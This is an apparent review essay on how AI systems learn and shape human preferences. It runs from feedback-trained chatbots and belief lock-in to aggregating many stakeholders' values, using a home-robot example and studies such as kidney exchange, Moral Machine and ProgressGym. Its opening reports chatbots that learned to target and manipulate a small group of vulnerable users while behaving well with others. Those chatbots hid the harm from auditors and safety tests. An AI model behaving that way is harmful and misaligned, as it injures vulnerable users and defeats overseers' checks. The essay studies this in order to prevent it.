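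The researchers then repeated the therapy simulation with a population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. The fault is therefore hard to find, since an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Recognising these users may be harder in practice, because the simulation's prompts described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. However, a household robot would have months of observations from which to recognise them.

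Two countermeasures had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from that data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

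These results show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit weaknesses in people's feedback. They are weaker evidence about preference change, because most of the simulated users wanted the same thing throughout. The users who were unsure about smoking come closest to Rosa's case. But the researchers call that setting unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience and rated the chatbot well.

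*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) mathematically models a feedback loop in which people tell an AI what they think, the AI learns from them and repeats it, and they take the repetition as new evidence. The same evidence then counts twice. The paper proves that if the loop amplifies beliefs instead of damping them, the group can become permanently confident in something false. With 101 participants, the loop amplifies beliefs if people and the AI each give the other's stated belief more than a tenth of its full weight.

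That threshold makes sense if 100 people share one AI. A belief that goes out to all of them and back returns at 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 times its original strength, and anything above 1 grows. A robot that learns only from Rosa would return her belief at a hundredth of its strength, and even complete trust on both sides would only raise this to 1. The result is therefore more relevant to a model that many households share than to Rosa's personal profile. It also leaves out forces that work against lock-in, such as people finding things out for themselves, and the paper treats their combined effect as an open question.

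### Evidence from people

The most direct human evidence comes from laboratory work by Adomavicius and colleagues (2013, cited in Carroll and colleagues' recommender study), who found that people's ratings of an item moved towards the rating a recommender had displayed. The robot should therefore ask Rosa to rate a film before it shows her its prediction.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews a wider range of studies. In an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts people saw altered the emotions they expressed in their own posts. In a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies observed real people, but they measured moods, opinions and habits more than lasting preferences. In the first study, the researchers chose how to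 change the posts, so it does not show what a system would learn to do on its own.

Kanwal and Tran also describe research on how choosing something can make people like it more. This happens most often when their initial preference is weak or uncertain. If so, Rosa's robot could easily lead her to prefer calls to audiobooks, or the reverse, because she liked them equally, but it would have more trouble putting her off soup.

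None of these studies followed people through the full loop, in which a system learns someone's preferences, changes them by acting on them, and then learns the changed ones. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted preference change recommenders cause in practice. The claim that systems have an incentive to change people is therefore much better supported than any estimate of how much they change them.

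### Penalties and psychological models

The recommender study's penalty requires a forecast of how people would change with and without the system. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how those users would respond to new recommenders. It ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated their scores. An unpenalised recommender trained on the forecasts had a combined score of 3.36, compared with a forecast of 7.17. A system trained to score highly on such forecasts will tend to find the cases where they are too optimistic.

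Choosing a baseline is even harder in a home. Random recommendations are a tolerable stand-in for having no recommender, but a robot that ordered groceries and made phone calls at random would not show how Rosa would live without a robot. Her habits from before she had the robot are a better guide, though they become less relevant every year. Life without the robot may also be worse. If Rosa would have grown lonelier and stopped wanting company, a penalty for departing from that baseline would penalize the robot for helping her stay sociable.

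Forecasts could draw on psychology as well as on records of past choices. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei et al., 2022) proposes building models of preference change from known psychological effects. Two of these are mere exposure, in which people come to like what they encounter often, and adaptation, in which a repeated pleasure wears off. They would change Rosa's enjoyment of her audiobooks in opposite directions. A two-week break could help show which effect is stronger. Her enjoyment should recover if she had grown tired of the audiobooks, but a liking that came from exposure should not increase.

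Such models are useful because nobody can gather enough data on Rosa alone to estimate how she responds to every kind of suggestion. But they describe how preferences change, not which changes are acceptable. A company could use the same model of exposure to avoid steering Rosa or to steer her more efficiently.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran assume that influence is unavoidable and often good, so they aim to govern it. They object that ParetoUD will usually recommend doing nothing, because inaction always passes its test. Their framework extends Carroll and colleagues' formalism by tracking the person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates the system's actions from the form of the interaction, which designers choose. For example, putting a call through is an action, while the wording "Do you want to be disturbed?" is part of the interaction's form, and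 either can change what Rosa wants.

The system should improve the person's well-being within five constraints. It should not set her short-term wants against her deeper commitments. She should endorse the result when she looks back. The system should keep its influence on her preferences below a set limit. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

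The constraint on beliefs looks the most practical because it would forbid the false booking confirmations, and a developer can check it without deciding which preferences are best. Looking back is a weaker safeguard because it has the same flaw as final reward. A robot that made Rosa content with her isolation would pass this test, so the influence budget has to prevent that.

The system calculates the budget by comparing the person's expected preferences with those she would have under a baseline policy and adding up the gap over time. If the robot keeps Rosa's liking for calls 0.1 below the baseline for five months, it uses up 0.5. A second limit is supposed to control how fast preferences change, but as written it caps the size of the gap at each moment, so a gap that opened overnight counts the same as one that took a year to open.

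Using expected preferences causes a more serious problem. When Rosa liked calls and audiobooks equally, chance decided whether she ended up choosing audiobooks 80% or 20% of the time. The average of the two is 50%, the same as it would have been without the robot, so the budget would count no influence even though the robot changed her substantially in either case. A better measure would compare the whole range of possible outcomes, or be based on what the robot did after that first week.

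*Constructive Alignment* includes no experiment and leaves open the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should depend on the system's purpose, so a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is wrong when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. The framework is best read as a list of what designers have to decide and measure.

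A much simpler precaution for Rosa's evenings would be for the robot to toss a coin each evening to decide whether to mention the call or the audiobook first. One lucky week would then give neither an advantage, and the robot could compare her choices under the two orders to see how much its suggestions affect her. While she likes both equally, she is no worse off with either order. If she develops a clear preference, the robot can follow it most evenings and toss the coin only occasionally. It will make a few poor suggestions this way, but it can still tell her preference from its own influence.

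## Models of several people and of changing populations

Rosa's robot has hundreds of entries about her, a dozen about her daughter and only one entry, which was wrong, about the carer. The numbers differ because the robot learns from what people tell it. Rosa gives it orders all day and her daughter replies to its messages, but the carer has never told it anything, although she spends six hours a day in front of its camera.

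### People who never instruct the system

The robot can learn something about the carer by watching her. Suppose 30% of carers mind appearing in pictures. Those who mind step out of view 60% of the time when the robot raises its camera, and the others happen to do so 20% of the time. If this carer steps out three times running, the probability that she minds rises to about 92%. If she stays three times running, it falls to about 5%. But she may have stayed because she was helping Rosa into a chair and couldn't leave. The robot should ignore those occasions, because she would have stayed whether or not she minded.

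Rosa might also tell the robot that the carer doesn't mind. This is weak evidence, because the carer works for Rosa and so has a reason not to complain.

Until the robot has better evidence, it needs a default. Suppose that including the carer makes a picture worth 2 to the daughter, while a version that crops her out is worth 1.5. If being included does 10 units of harm to a carer who minds, the extra 0.5 is worth the risk only if fewer than 5% of carers mind. The robot should therefore crop her out until somebody has asked her. (The calculation puts the daughter's pleasure and the carer's privacy on one scale, which is itself a moral choice, and if the law requires consent, the calculation doesn't apply.)

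Caution isn't always the right default. If the robot left the kitchen whenever the carer came in, in case she didn't want it there, Rosa would get no help with lunch. The robot can't take back a picture, but it can stay in the kitchen and leave if the carer objects.

To guess the carer's wishes more accurately, the robot would have to record when she arrives, how she moves and whom she talks to, and she never agreed to that. Asking her one question is less intrusive, and the robot then needs to store only her answer and its date.

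### Negotiation while the system runs

The carer's wishes may still conflict with the daughter's once the robot has learned both. Autili and colleagues propose that systems treat ethical preferences as requirements that they revise in operation, and that they also negotiate such conflicts as they arise. The negotiation stays within fixed limits set by law and safety rules. For the wildlife drone, it would balance collecting good data against protecting residents' privacy and avoiding disturbance to animals. Some of these conflicts appear only after the drone has been delivered, for instance when a village holds a festival under the flight path.

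Under the proposal, such a negotiation must weigh different values without reducing them to a single score, and it must include people whom the system affects only indirectly. The system should also record the preferences, limits and circumstances behind each decision so that an auditor can check it later. Autili and colleagues add that the procedure raises its own ethical questions, such as who takes part and what each party gets to know.

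In Rosa's home, negotiation could lead to an agreement that nobody had thought to request. The carer might accept pictures taken in the living room if the robot stays out of the kitchen while she cooks, and the daughter might not care which room she sees.

None of this has been tested yet, though the researchers plan simulations, case studies and user studies. The paper leaves open how to adapt existing negotiation software, which mostly handles prices and resources, to values that people can't trade at a fixed rate. It also leaves open how to represent people who cannot or do not take part, how to keep the bargaining fast enough, and how a system can learn from feedback without letting someone manipulate it.

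A bargain also reflects the power of the people who make it. A carer who fears for her job may agree to almost anything, so she depends on the fixed limits more than Rosa does. A program could bargain for her using an ethical profile, but only if she had filled one in.

### Weights from a public survey

When negotiating each decision is impractical, designers can survey people in advance and build the results into the system. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Patients with willing but medically incompatible donors join a pool, and an algorithm looks for swaps among the pairs that allow as many transplants as possible. Several sets of swaps may allow the same number, so the algorithm needs a way to break ties.

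The researchers asked 100 people which facts about a patient should and should not count. Age came up 80 times as something that should count, though the question had mentioned it as an example. Habits such as drinking came up 53 times and general health 44 times. The researchers used these three factors to describe eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Then 289 online workers chose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

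Fitting the noisy-choice model to these 8,092 choices gave the young, healthy light drinker a score of 1, the same patient with cancer in remission 0.24, and the old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003. In this version of the model, the chance that someone chooses a patient is that patient's score divided by the sum of the two patients' scores, so someone would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time (1/1.24).

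*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) argues against using these scores as measures of social benefit. Even if nine people in ten would save a young patient rather than an old one, the young patient's life isn't necessarily worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues reduced this problem by using the scores only to break ties, because nobody in the survey had compared saving two patients with saving three. When they tried evenly spaced scores in the same order, the results hardly changed.

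Using the scores to break ties had a large effect on which patients were matched. In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found a match for about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients with the highest score nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with blood types that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O.

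A single model for everyone also can't distinguish disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty. If 60% of people always choose one patient and 40% always choose the other, the scores are the same as if everyone chose the first patient 60% of the time. Both probably occur, since people reverse some of these judgements when asked again. Freedman and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and don't recommend using the weights in a real exchange. They think that would need input from patients, donors and surgeons.

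### Voting among models of individuals

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person before combining them. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors see a self-driving car with failed brakes and choose which of two groups it should spare. About 1.3 million people made 18 million choices. Each person's model has 23 weights, for features such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers averaged the weights across people, and the car would choose the option that scores highest under the averaged weights, but only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle it.

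The paper proves that, once the individual models have been averaged, the same option is an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. This seems to remove the need to choose a voting rule, but the averaging itself can overrule a majority. Suppose two people favour option A by 1 and a third favours option B by 5. The average then favours B by 1, even though two of the three would usually choose A. The 5 may reflect very consistent answers rather than a strong wish, since both produce large weights.

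To see how often this matters, the researchers compared the average model with a vote among the individual models. They used the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. The two methods chose the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

Both methods rely on the same individual models, so those figures don't show that the system predicts what people want. Each visitor answered only about 14 questions, which is too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten weights each, the models picked the right winner 84% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92% of the time with 100. Later work by Kim and colleagues improved predictions by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's.

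Critics also object to the system's purpose. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the website was originally meant to describe people's preferences, and that some of its creators then proposed using the data to automate decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a "credible" decision is not necessarily ethical, and that leaving race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas is itself an ethical choice. The Moral Machine did include gender and profession, which Noothigattu and colleagues concede is contentious. The kidney researchers handled this better by first asking people which facts should count, although a prejudiced public could still give a bad answer.

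Voting is also a poor way to protect a minority. In Rosa's home, the vote on filming the carer might go two to one against her.

### Models that stakeholders build themselves

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system with far fewer voters, whom the researchers got to know much better. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. But a fairer distribution could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

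Over a year, 23 people took part: staff members, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. Each first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. A computer learned a model from each person's choices. Those who continued also wrote their own scoring rules, and many then answered more comparisons. Finally, 15 people saw both of their models as graphs, without being told which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

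On 50 new comparisons per person, the learned models matched about 83% of people's choices on average and the written rules about 78%. Results varied widely between people, and one volunteer's learned model matched only 56% of her choices, while her rules matched 80%. An employee of a recipient organisation preferred his rules even though they predicted his choices less well than his learned model did (76% against 90%), because he thought that policy should follow from principles. Writing the rules also changed some people's views. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter.

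For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The participants thought some groups should have more say than others, and on average gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A dispatcher sees the top 12 recommendations, with the reasons for them, and makes the final choice. In a test on past donations, the system distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient.

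Under the Borda count, removing losing options can change which of the remaining options wins. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with two voters and five options. One voter ranks them x, u, v, y, w and the other y, w, x, u, v, so x wins with 6 points to 5 for y. If u and v are no longer available, y wins by 3 points to 2, although neither voter has changed her mind about x and y. A pantry could therefore lose a donation because two other pantries were closed that day. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their average model doesn't have this problem, but Lee and colleagues apply the Borda count to the individual rankings, so their system may have it.

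The people who eat the food had no models. The researchers explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them, much as Rosa speaks for her carer. The researchers planned to look for ways to include them later.

### When the group changes and its members do not

A model of a group can go stale even if nobody in the group changes their mind. Suppose 60% of a housing association's residents support a rule that lets robots film in the corridors. Each year a fifth of the residents leave, and only 30% of the newcomers support the rule. If those who leave have the same views as those who stay, support after a year is

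0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

After two years it is 49%, and the rule has lost its majority. Support continues to fall towards 30%, the level among newcomers.

| Residents replaced each year | Support after one year | After two years | After five years | Majority lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.5% | 57% | 53% | 8 years |
| 10% | 57% | 54% | 48% | 4 years |
| 20% | 54% | 49% | 40% | 2 years |

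A survey of the current residents would show that support has fallen, but not whether people had changed their minds or moved out. To find out why, the association would also need to ask the original residents again. Asking only them would not reveal the fall in support, because those who remain would give the same answers as before.

When a group's members change, the way to update the system depends on how it stores their preferences. If each person has a separate model, as in the food charity's system, updating means removing the models of people who leave and adding models for newcomers. If one set of weights represents everyone, as in the kidney scores, updating it requires a new survey. Turnover can be quick. During the year of the food study, eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed.

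The same thing can happen in Rosa's home. If the agency sends a new carer in June, the entry "the carer agrees to pictures" becomes unreliable, although neither carer has changed her mind. The robot should attach the permission to a named person and return to its default when someone new arrives.

### Old surveys, old texts and public consultations

The kidney survey took place in 2016 and 2017, so a hospital that used its weights today would be applying views that people gave about a decade ago. Language models have the same problem, because their training text was written over many years and the ratings that shape their answers come from particular people at a particular time.

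Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, study this problem over centuries. They worry that AI systems trained on today's views will reinforce those views in users and so entrench moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. To test possible remedies, they used texts from 1221 to 2022 to train a smaller and a larger language model for each century from the 13th to the 21st. These 18 models represent the people of their time. The researchers score each model on 19 aspects of morality and worldview, based on its answers to a 5,104-item questionnaire.

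ProgressGym sets three tasks, each of which moves forward one century at a time. In the first, a system has to keep up with changing values, and in the second, it has to anticipate later ones. The third adds a feedback loop in which the system learns from simulated people and they are then trained on its answers.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that learn from the latest values with systems that also extrapolate from past trends. With DPO, which needs no separate reward model, the best system without extrapolation did slightly better even at anticipating later values (31.7 against 31.3). With a separate reward model, the best extrapolating system did better (29.5 against 23.3). The researchers call the results exploratory.

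They also report that the historical models have only a limited ability to reflect how values changed. One likely reason is that every model began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so the 13th-century model may well reproduce some 21st-century opinions. The texts are almost entirely in English, and for most of the period they come from the small part of the population that could write. Models spaced a century apart are also of little help in deciding how often to update a system that people use for a few years. And because every person is replaced between one step and the next, we can't tell from the data whether values changed because people changed their minds or because new people took their place.

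The second task also rewards a system for being close to later values, whatever they are. Abolishing slavery was progress, but a view isn't better just because it came later. Even if a system forecasts values correctly, it's an open question whether it should act on values that the people it serves don't hold yet.

Asking people is a more direct way to keep a system current. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two consultations asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show whether opinion changed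 in between.

Asking a new sample the same questions could show a change in support for a principle. If support fell from 60% to 54%, as in the first year of the housing example, comparing two random samples of 1,000 people would reveal the fall about three times in four. After two years, when support had reached 49%, the comparison would almost certainly reveal it.
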